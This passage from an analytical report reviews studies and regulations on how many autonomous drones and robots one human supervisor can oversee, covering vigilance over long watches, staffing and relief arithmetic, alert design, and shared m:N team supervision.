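People who interacted more with the system found targets sooner, but their software tracked those targets less well, perhaps because they changed the schedule more often. The extra activity may not be why they found targets sooner, since keen people may both click more and search better. Regular video gamers did worse at destroying hostile targets, so a navy should not assume that gamers will make good supervisors on quiet missions.

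Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues report in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* that the two best performers coped in very different ways. The best was distracted for only 10 per cent of the time. The second-best, whose score was similar, was distracted for about 45 per cent of the time, slightly more than average, but switched between the mission and other activities in a regular cycle.

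The follow-up study tested whether a machine could prompt other people to follow such a cycle. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions on different days, with four vehicles and six targets. In one session, they heard doorbell-like chimes through wireless headphones. The chimes became more and then less frequent in a repeating pattern, to draw the students' attention back to the mission at intervals.

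The chimes had no significant effect on performance or on how the students divided their attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students found the chimes confusing when they were already working. Mkrtchyan and colleagues see a sign that chimes may help highly distracted people, because the most distracted student scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. One person's results are not enough to justify fitting an alarm.

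These students were distracted for an average of only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier study. The job was much the same, but the pay was higher ($400 for two sessions, against $125 for one), phone calls were not allowed and most of the students were not easily bored. How closely people watch a quiet mission apparently depends a great deal on the person and the setting. It also depends on familiarity. The students were distracted for about 9 per cent of their first session and 15 per cent of their second, and several said they no longer felt the need to watch so closely. A supervisor who has had months of uneventful missions may watch even less closely.

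### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can, based on a field trial at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. The trial was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A commander in a virtual-reality headset looked at a model of a training town and gave orders, such as to inspect the outside of a building, to groups of small drones and ground robots, some of them simulated. Software could choose the vehicles, which then found their own way and returned when their batteries ran low.

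Shifts lasted between 1 and 3.5 hours. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were overloads, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 95 per cent of estimates were normal and that the longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. These figures appear to describe one part of one mission, not the whole trial. That part must have lasted at least about 72 minutes for the longest overload to fit within the remaining 5 per cent.

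The researchers measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not missed events. The commanders completed their missions, but they may still have noticed some alerts late or not at all. They also had little detecting to do, because coded tags represented enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots recognised the tags automatically. The commanders did not have to pick a faint mark out of clutter, which is a radar operator's hardest task.

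The overload figure is probably too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. That average did not rise at busy moments, when the commander had the most to watch. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and voice recordings were missing for some shifts.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and normally used it for three to eight hours a week, so the trial shows what experts can do. Their fatigue ratings averaged about 52 out of 100 on two morning shifts of three hours or more, and between 18 and 51 on five shorter shifts. But the team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, in cold buildings and tents, so the ratings can't show how tiring it is to command robots for three hours.

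The person supervising the robots had help from others, who set them out, changed batteries and watched for safety problems. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same programme that divided the human work into five roles, with separate people to command the swarm, operate it and monitor its communications.

### Delivery drones

A later study at the delivery-drone company Wing, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), tested six professional pilots in two simulated one-hour sessions. The first averaged 27 or 31 drones in the air, depending on the pilot's group, and the second averaged 76, with a maximum of 96. The drones made deliveries without help while the pilot watched for approaching aircraft and bad weather. The pilot could pause the system so that no more drones took off.

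Before the sessions, the researchers predicted workload with the formula

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones, ln is the natural logarithm and r sets how fast the workload grows. They chose r = 0.5, so going from 29 drones to 76 raises the predicted workload by 18 per cent. If each drone added the same amount of work, the rise would be about 160 per cent. They reasoned that a person can scan a group of drones without studying each one.

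Even this formula was too pessimistic. The researchers used it to predict average scores of about 78 and 92, well above the overload threshold of 60. The estimates from body sensors were about 29 in both sessions, and no pilot came near the threshold.

Adams and colleagues say their results debunk the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones. That claim is too strong for a study of six people. Every pilot did the session with more drones second, so practice could have hidden some of the extra load. The result also applies only to drones that rarely need help. If each drone sent back images to judge, the work would grow much faster as drones were added.

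The study did include one event that pilots could miss. About 52 minutes into each session, a line of text in a weather window changed to show high winds or low cloud, and the pilot was supposed to pause deliveries. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries when the researchers next asked about the system's status, more than two minutes after the change. Three still had not when asked again, more than five minutes after the change.

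The researchers had told all but the first two pilots roughly when to expect a weather update, so at least two of the four were slow despite a warning. Only 3 per cent of the pilots' glances were at the weather window, compared with 49 per cent at the display of nearby aircraft, so an alert person could easily have missed the change. Pilots did much better in the second session, even with more than twice as many drones, probably because they had learned to check the weather.

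The number of drones is therefore an unlikely cause of the delays. The effect of time is unclear because the weather always changed near the end of the hour, so there were no earlier responses to compare. Estimated workload fell during quiet periods. For the pilots who started with 31 drones, it went from 34 in the first ten minutes to about 25 in the fifth ten-minute period. However, the researchers interrupted each pilot 30 times an hour with questions about workload and the state of the system. Without these interruptions, a pilot's attention might drift further on a normal shift.

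### How many vehicles, and for how long

The swarm and delivery studies mainly address how many vehicles one person can supervise. That number seems to be very large if the vehicles operate autonomously, but these studies can't show how long a person can keep supervising them. The Florida and MIT studies do address duration, and performance or attention declined in both, although each person had only four vehicles. Those two studies can't show how many vehicles a person can handle.

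Busy time can show whether a supervisor has enough time to respond, but not whether the supervisor will be looking at the right moment in the third hour. Hart's participants needed 1.87 per cent of their time to supervise four vehicles. If the work grew in proportion, one person could supervise about 150 vehicles before being busy 70 per cent of the time, the level that the same laboratory had aimed for in a study of moderate workload. Yet with only four vehicles, Hart's participants were distracted for 44 per cent of the session.

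Supervising more vehicles might make it easier to stay alert, because there would be more to do. If so, the supervisor of a quiet group of four may need relief sooner than the supervisor of a moderately busy group of 20. The benefit would end once so many decisions arrived together that the supervisor could not make them all in time. The unit would then need to give each person fewer vehicles, since shorter stints would not stop decisions from arriving together.

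About 45 minutes is a reasonable first limit for a supervisor who has to judge difficult images. In the Florida simulation with unreliable software, accuracy began to fall at about that point and participants left more images unopened. This limit is longer than the half-hour for a quiet radar search, which suits a job with slower handovers. But it rests on one experiment with students, and nothing in the swarm or delivery studies justifies extending it to a three-hour watch.

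A unit could set a better limit by planting events of equal difficulty at different times. In the Wing simulation, for example, half the pilots could get the bad weather ten minutes into the session and the other half after 52 minutes, with some supervising 30 drones and others 76. The unit would have reason to shorten the stint if pilots responded more slowly at 52 minutes, and to reduce the number of drones if they responded more slowly with 76.

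## Relief and cross-checking for many vehicles

A supervisor of 20 vehicles who has judged drone images for 45 minutes should probably leave the screen, but then someone else has to take over all 20. A second checker would have to look at the same 20 vehicles. Both arrangements need more staff, and armed forces want one person to oversee many vehicles partly to reduce staffing.

### People per post

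A week has 168 hours, so if each person stands watch for 40 of them, a unit needs 168/40 = 4.2 people to keep one post filled. (On a schedule of three hours on and nine off, each sailor stands 42 hours a week, so the unit needs four.) If operators spend half of each watch away from the screen, the unit needs twice as many people, or 8.4. If two people watch the screen together and both get that relief, it needs 16.8.

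If each post covers 20 vehicles, the unit supervises about 4.8 vehicles per person on its roll without relief, 2.4 with relief, and 1.2 with relief and a second watcher. With both arrangements, each post would have to cover 80 vehicles to get back to 4.8. Leave, illness and training make all these figures worse. If they take up a tenth of the time that people would otherwise spend on watch, a post with both arrangements needs 18.7 people instead of 16.8.

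If the unit instead starts from two-person crews, such as a Predator's pilot and sensor operator, 20 aircraft need 168 people even without relief. One post covering 20 vehicles needs 4.2 people, about 164 fewer. Relief and a second watcher add 12.6 people, or 8 per cent of that saving. A unit that can really give 20 vehicles to one person therefore saves more than enough people to relieve and check that person properly.

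Relief also requires fewer extra people if operators do useful work away from the screen. With a multiple of 8.4, the time off screen adds up to the work of 4.2 people. If a share u of that time goes to jobs that the unit would have to fill anyway, relief requires only 4.2(1 − u) extra people. In the wartime four-man radar crews, u was close to 1. In a drone unit, operators could prepare briefings and write reports. They could also review recorded video, but that would give their eyes little rest.

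### Sharing a group of vehicles

A team can share all its vehicles instead of dividing them into fixed groups. Engineers call this m:N supervision, in which m people jointly oversee N vehicles. Suppose four operators have 80 vehicles, and each vehicle needs a person's attention 1 per cent of the time. If each operator has 20 vehicles, each is busy 20 per cent of the time, so one alert in five has to wait. If any free operator can take an alert, it has to wait only when all four are busy. The probability of that is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600, if their busy periods are independent.

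This figure is too favourable, because sharing itself makes operators busy at the same time. While one of them deals with an alert, the next alert goes to a colleague who would otherwise have been free. The usual formula for a queue with four servers allows for this:

C = W / (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + W), where W = (a⁴/24) × 4/(4 − a)

C is the probability that an alert has to wait, and a is the average number of busy operators, which is 0.8 here. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that most are short but a few take much longer. By this formula, an alert has to wait about one time in 100, which is still much less often than one time in five.

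A team can also share relief. If five people take turns at four displays, each spends 48 minutes of every hour watching and 12 minutes away. That is close to the 45-minute limit suggested by the Florida simulation, and it needs one extra person on watch instead of four. They can change places one at a time, so three people who know the current situation always stay at their displays. A sixth person could check the four displays in turn. The table compares these options for 80 vehicles, with 4.2 people on the roll for each person on watch.

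| Arrangement | People on watch | People on the roll | Vehicles per person on the roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators without relief | 4 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| Five operators sharing four displays | 5 | 21.0 | 3.8 |
| The same five and one roving checker | 6 | 25.2 | 3.2 |
| Two operators alternating at each display | 8 | 33.6 | 2.4 |
| Two pairs alternating at each display | 16 | 67.2 | 1.2 |

The roving checker requires fewer staff than full-time pairs but sees each display for only a quarter of the time. If one person detects 70 per cent of brief events and misses are independent, adding the checker raises detection to about 75 per cent, while a full-time pair detects 91 per cent. The gain per added person is the same, because the checker covers four displays. The checker does better than that only if the visits also make operators more careful, as they did with the trainees at Fort Bliss.

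An operator who takes a colleague's alert has to find out what the vehicle was doing, which may take longer than the decision itself. The queue formula leaves out this time. The team can limit the delay by sending each alert to the vehicle's usual operator first and passing it on only when that person is busy. Roughly four in five alerts then reach someone who already knows the vehicle.

### When many alerts arrive together

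Sharing vehicles among operators speeds up the response when an attack affects one operator's vehicles, but not when an enemy makes every operator busy at once. Suppose an attack or jamming triggers an alert from all 80 vehicles at the same moment, and each alert takes 20 seconds to deal with. With fixed groups, each of the four operators needs 400 seconds to clear 20 alerts. A shared team needs just as long, because no operator has spare time to help another. Calling back the fifth operator from a break would shorten this only to 320 seconds. If the attack affects only one operator's 20 vehicles, sharing cuts the time from 400 seconds to 100.

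Rare attacks also make long-run averages misleading. Suppose attacks keep all four operators busy for 2 per cent of the time, and their busy periods are otherwise independent. If each operator is still busy 20 per cent of the time overall, all four are busy at once about 2.1 per cent of the time, instead of 0.16 per cent. Most important alerts would arrive during the attacks, so the share of them that have to wait would be much higher still.

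Civil planners also worry about problems that could affect many aircraft at once, even without an enemy. In *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, Lacher (2025) compiled the ideas of experts in a NASA working group on m:N supervision. They warned that large numbers of aircraft could lose their control link at the same time. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), which covers the whole group's July meeting, lists other possible causes of such problems, including hacking, bad weather, satellite navigation faults and a failure at the operations centre.

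One remedy is to give the vehicles a safe default action, so that a lost link doesn't require an immediate decision. The experts in Lacher's group suggested that an aircraft might continue to its planned destination and land. Armed drones could return to base or circle in a safe area. This gives the operators time, but it may also let an enemy end a drone's surveillance by jamming its link so that it returns to base.

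Another common plan is to give a vehicle in trouble its own operator. Aptima describes a scheme from NASA's Langley Research Center in which a supervisor hands an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, who concentrates on that aircraft alone. In a team of four with 80 aircraft, one handover leaves three people to supervise the other 79, and four handovers at once would leave nobody to supervise the other 76. Lacher's group also considered dedicated pilots for take-off, landing and other busy phases, and noted that this would require enough available pilots who already understood the situation.

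### What experiments with teams found

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) compared teams with single operators. Experienced military drone operators watched a building through drone cameras, reported every vehicle that entered or left, and followed suspicious ones. Each team member had one drone. A single operator had all the drones, along with software tools that the teams did not have. These tools could, for example, make one drone's camera follow another's or move through a list of points.

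| Measure | Team of two | One person with two drones | Team of three | One person with three drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving (per cent) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Missed vehicles entering (per cent) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Vehicles reported more than once (per cent) | 15 | 5 | 25 | 8 |
| Time to settle into the mission (minutes) | 10 | 2 | 13 | 3.5 |

Porat and colleagues report that teams of three did significantly better than one person with three drones, missing fewer vehicles. However, only eight men took part in this comparison, enough for two separate teams of three, so the statistical result must rest mainly on repeated trials with the same people. Teams of two did no better than one person with two drones and found the work so calm that it was boring.

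The teams reported many vehicles twice. A duplicate report is a small nuisance on a radar watch, but a commander who receives two reports of the same suspicious car may send people after two cars. The long settling time is a bigger problem for relief, because a team that takes 13 minutes to settle and is completely replaced every half-hour would spend nearly half its time settling. Replacing one member at a time should do much less harm, but Porat and colleagues did not test it.

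With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the feeds, while four-person teams talked constantly and reported the same vehicles many times. Porat and colleagues concluded that one person could control the cameras and missions of at most three drones. Their practical target was two per operator, with a third when necessary. They thought an operator could supervise up to six if the drones covered related areas.

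In the same study, one person did better than a team when the camera views overlapped, because the team had to work out who was looking at what, but a team did better when the views were unrelated. It therefore makes sense for a unit to give neighbouring vehicles to the same person, and to hand over whole areas when someone takes a break.

Dividing the work by job may be better still. In another of their experiments, one person who both drove a ground robot along a border fence and kept watch missed 6 per cent of the obstacles in the robot's path and 5 per cent of the hazards on the fence. A pair who split the driving and the watching missed 3 per cent of the obstacles and 2 per cent of the hazards. One person who only watched the cameras of five robots did almost as well as the pair, missing 4 and 3 per cent. If each robot still needed a driver, five robots would need six people instead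 of ten. Only three people did the five-robot job, so the idea is promising but the result is too tentative to plan around.

Other researchers are still working out how much work coordination adds. In *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) considered the best way to divide work among crews with several aircraft unknown. They combined an analysis of the work, computer models and experiments with people, so that each method could make up for the limits of the others. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to examine how much complexity comes from coordinating several aircraft between several people. It varied the workload, the number of operators and the way they divided the work. The queue formula needs this comparison because it assumes that coordination adds no work.

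Adams gave the NASA working group further results from the research on Wing's delivery drones. Pilots had to keep the drones clear of other aircraft, which approached one or two at a time. According to Aptima, performance did not depend on how many drones the pilots supervised or how many bases the drones flew from. When two aircraft approached at once, the pilots' estimated workload was the lowest of any condition, yet they were less aware of the situation. Supervisors can evidently lose track of events without being overloaded, so a team that calls for help only when workload is high would sometimes call too late.

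The working group has moved away from looking for a single best ratio. Some of its members now write m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, events that require a person to step in. They are building simulations of how exceptions pile up and in what order people deal with them. Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* describes the aim as running a scenario thousands of times to find out how it leads to safety problems. This is better than counting aircraft, but the results will depend on how likely the modellers think each exception is, and an enemy who knows their estimates can deliberately cause a combination they considered unlikely.

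### Alerts in place of continuous watching

If software raises an alert whenever something needs attention, nobody has to watch 20 feeds without a break. Porat and colleagues tested this by having operators check whether each drone was working properly. At first, five operators each compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and they found supervising five drones exhausting within an hour. When the display marked out-of-range readings, they noticed most faults within about five seconds. After further changes to the display, one person could supervise 15 drones.

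In the same experiment, operators were slow to notice a problem that had no alert. When the software marked only faulty readings, they took about three minutes to notice that a drone had left its planned route. Adding an alert for this cut the time to five seconds. Finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average until the researchers added graphs of each reading over time. With the graphs, operators nearly always found the cause in under five minutes, but they could supervise only ten drones because they spent more time on each fault. Alerts help people quickly notice problems that a designer has anticipated, but people may spend the time saved investigating those problems.

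False alerts set another limit. Suppose each of 20 vehicles raises two false alerts an hour and each alert takes 20 seconds to dismiss. The supervisor then spends 22 per cent of the watch dismissing them. If a real threat appears once in 100 hours, there are 4,000 false alerts for every real one, and a sensible supervisor will soon dismiss them almost automatically. If the designer makes the software stricter to prevent this, it will miss more real threats, which nobody else is watching for.

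A system that relies on alerts can also never detect more than its software does. If the software catches 95 per cent of threats and the supervisor accepts 90 per cent of the true alerts, together they catch 85.5 per cent. A supervisor who also glances at the feeds and notices 30 per cent of what the software missed adds only 1.5 percentage points. In this case the unit would gain more by helping the supervisor judge alerts than by asking for more watching. But if new camouflage cuts the software's detection rate to 40 per cent, the same glances add 18 points.

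Software can also help choose which alert to answer first. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested this with 30 volunteers who each supervised six simulated drones. The drones produced 170 short tasks, in which the operator had to decide, before the drone left the area, whether a photograph contained a target. The software used gaze-tracker data and the time left for each task to suggest which drone to attend to next. It also turned a drone's time bar red when five seconds or less remained.

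People completed 97.3 per cent of the tasks with this system and 95.4 per cent without it. They got 90.4 per cent right with it and 88.4 per cent without it. Each gain amounts to about three tasks out of 170. The volunteers already completed nearly every task without the system, which left little room for improvement, so a busier mission might show a larger benefit. The new features were all introduced together, so the performance figures can't show whether the gaze tracking helped or whether a red bar would have worked as well.

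### Software as a second observer

Software used as a second observer can run around the clock and monitor all 20 feeds at once, and its performance doesn't drop because it has a partner. If the software detects 90 per cent of targets, an operator detects 70 per cent, and their misses are independent, together they detect 97 per cent. Even if relying on the software lowers the operator's own detection rate to 40 per cent, together they still detect 94 per cent.

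The result depends on whether the operator notices the targets that the software misses. If these are mostly vehicles under netting, and the operator sees only a fifth of them, the combined figure is 92 per cent, barely better than the software alone. The operator and the software look through the same camera, so fog, glare or a false picture sent by an enemy can defeat both. A second copy of the software would not help, because it would make the same mistakes. A unit would gain more by adding software that uses a different sensor, such as radar.

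Checks are most independent when the person reports first and the software then compares its own result. A supervisor of 20 vehicles can't look at everything first, so the software usually reports first and the person checks it. People in that role tend to check less as the software proves reliable. As a compromise, the unit could hide the software's result on a small random sample of images and have the supervisor judge them without help. This would also give the unit a running estimate of how well the person and the software each detect targets.

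Lacher's group proposed software to monitor the automation. It would continuously check sensor data and each aircraft's behaviour, and alert a person to anything abnormal, including failures the designers had not foreseen. This approach depends on dangerous events looking unusual. A failing engine generally does, but an enemy drone that joins normal traffic at normal speed may not.

A more modest use of gaze tracking seems more reliable. Software could list the feeds that the supervisor hasn't looked at for ten minutes, or call a colleague if the supervisor's eyes have been closed for several seconds. But it can't detect whether the supervisor is thinking about what is on the screen.

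### Test signals that call for relief

A unit could measure alertness and relieve people when it falls, instead of relieving everyone at a fixed time. One way to measure it is to plant artificial contacts among the real data, an approach that Mackie and colleagues studied for sonar operators. The equipment records whether the operator reports each one, then identifies it as a test so that nobody acts on it. The unit would relieve an operator who missed several in a row.

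A few tests give little information about one person. Suppose an alert operator detects 80 per cent of test contacts and a tired one detects 60 per cent. The table shows how well three possible rules would tell them apart.

| Tests in a stint | Misses that trigger relief | Alert operators relieved (per cent) | Tired operators relieved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 or more | 18 | 52 |
| 10 | 4 or more | 12 | 62 |
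| 20 | 7 or more | 9 | 75 |

With four tests, the rule catches about half of the tired operators and sends away nearly a fifth of the alert ones. Twenty tests work better but take up time. Contacts that come every minute or two make operators more willing to report, which also produces more false alarms.

The method also depends on operators being unable to recognise a test. If the artificial contacts look a little too clean, operators will learn to report those and may still miss a submarine. They may also stop taking contacts seriously when almost all of them turn out to be tests. With 20 vehicles, 20 tests an hour means only one per vehicle. That is enough to judge the supervisor's overall performance, but not to identify which feeds the supervisor neglects.

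Brain recordings could avoid some of these problems. In a study by the US Naval Health Research Center, people did a simulated sonar task in which they listened for noise bursts that came about ten times a minute and watched a screen for lines that appeared about once a minute. Software trained separately for each person used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to estimate the person's current chance of detecting a burst. This method needs no planted contacts during the watch, but each operator has to complete training sessions and wear a cap of sensors. An estimate based on frequent noise bursts might not apply to a person waiting hours for one contact.

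Whichever measure a unit uses, someone has to be available to take over when an operator needs relief. Relief on demand requires fewer people if most operators stay alert most of the time, because one spare person can then cover several posts. In the early morning, though, several operators will probably fail their tests within the same half-hour. The spare person is likely to be tired then too, so the tests work better alongside a fixed rotation than in place of it.

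### Rules and crews in 2025 and 2026

US civil rules forbid one person to operate several small drones at once (section 107.35 of the federal regulations), according to ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a university research alliance for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At the July 2025 meeting that Aptima summarised, Tim Beglau of the FAA said that operators of drones under 55 pounds could ask for a waiver. Larger drones could fly under Part 135, the rules for commercial air carriers, if the FAA granted an exemption. Seven companies were making deliveries under Part 135.

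The FAA was also preparing Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It had not published the proposal at the time of the meeting, and an executive order had set 1 February 2026 as the target for a final version. Beglau said the rule would end the need to renew exemptions, though it would make some operations harder.

Other regulators described what companies already did. In New Zealand, one person could supervise up to three drones spraying farm chemicals. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that one person to four drones was typical in Europe, and that some operators had reached one to ten when flying beyond the pilot's sight. European regulators set a limit for each operation based on the expected workload, including during emergencies. The table lists these civil figures alongside the trial and laboratory results.

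| Operation | Vehicles per person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Farm spraying in New Zealand | Up to 3 | Civil practice |
| Delivery and inspection in Europe | Typically 4, sometimes 10 | Civil practice |
| A European drone show | 300 per pilot, with five other staff | Approved civil event |
| Military reconnaissance in Porat and colleagues' laboratory | 2, or 3 when necessary | Target based on experiments |
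| Delivery drones at Wing | Up to 96 | Simulation |
| Robots at Fort Campbell | About 100, with a support team | Military field trial |

Crews control the most vehicles at once when the vehicles follow a fixed plan or rarely need a decision. The drone show flew 600 aircraft with two pilots, four observers and a project manager, so even there observers outnumbered pilots.

Information on how armed forces run such crews is much harder to find. The Royal Australian Air Force says that crews can now control several autonomous systems at once, but its summary gives no number and emphasises simulation. At the July 2025 meeting, Chris Lyman of the US Army described a long-term vision in which people and software agents work as peers. He also raised practical questions, such as how soldiers can hand over control while doing other jobs, and how the system can verify that the person taking control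 is authorised to do so. These are goals and open problems, not evidence that Army crews work this way every day. Aerospace America reports that military supervisors already track several tactical drones at once, but it doesn't say how many or for how long.

Rules on working hours seem to be further behind than rules on how many vehicles one person may supervise. Lacher's group asked, but did not answer, whether pilots of several aircraft would need new rest requirements, different limits on the length of a working day, and new procedures for shift changes and relief briefings. After the July meeting, the wider working group set up a subgroup on remote crews to cover roles and handovers. Commercial UAV News reported that the subgroup would work on a white paper at the group's next meeting in March. A unit that starts supervising many vehicles now will probably have to adapt its limits from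 radar, ship or air traffic work.

### How few supervisors could be enough

People who expect a few supervisors to manage large fleets argue that how often vehicles need help matters more than how many there are. Adding vehicles that fly themselves and rarely need help creates little work, as Adams and her colleagues found with delivery drones. Adams told the working group that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. On this view, a force should invest in vehicles that need fewer decisions and in tools that let people share the remaining ones. It would save so much over two-person crews that it could pay for regular breaks and a roving checker.

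They can also point out that having too little work is dangerous. The regulators at the July 2025 meeting agreed that a person who may have to take control of highly automated aircraft needs regular tasks to stay aware of the situation.

Doubters reply that we can learn little about a crisis from the calm hours. ASSURE reviewed about 100 publications on people supervising several drones and found no field studies of missions like the ones companies planned. Few of the experiments measured safety, for example by counting collisions or lost aircraft. Most relied on simulation, and many asked people how hard the work felt. An opponent will try to create the situation these studies left out, in which the links fail, the software misreads the pictures and every vehicle needs a decision.

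Operators in a simulation at NASA Langley told researchers that they couldn't monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to handle the routine parts. When shown still pictures of a display with ten vehicles instead of four, they expected to pay much less attention to each part of it. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the results, took them to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. Her conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the operators were giving opinions about pictures and did not supervise ten vehicles. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

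For military monitoring, the doubters have the stronger case whenever a person still has to find faint or disguised targets in the pictures. Porat and colleagues' expert operators struggled with three feeds. The software of 2026 may do far more of the searching than theirs did, but the unit then depends on that software when an enemy is trying to deceive it. For vehicles that mostly move supplies or patrol known routes, one supervisor for 20 seems reasonable if a shared team provides relief. A force could test its own figure by replaying logs of past alerts with teams of different sizes, then running an exercise in which an opposing team chooses when the alerts arrive.
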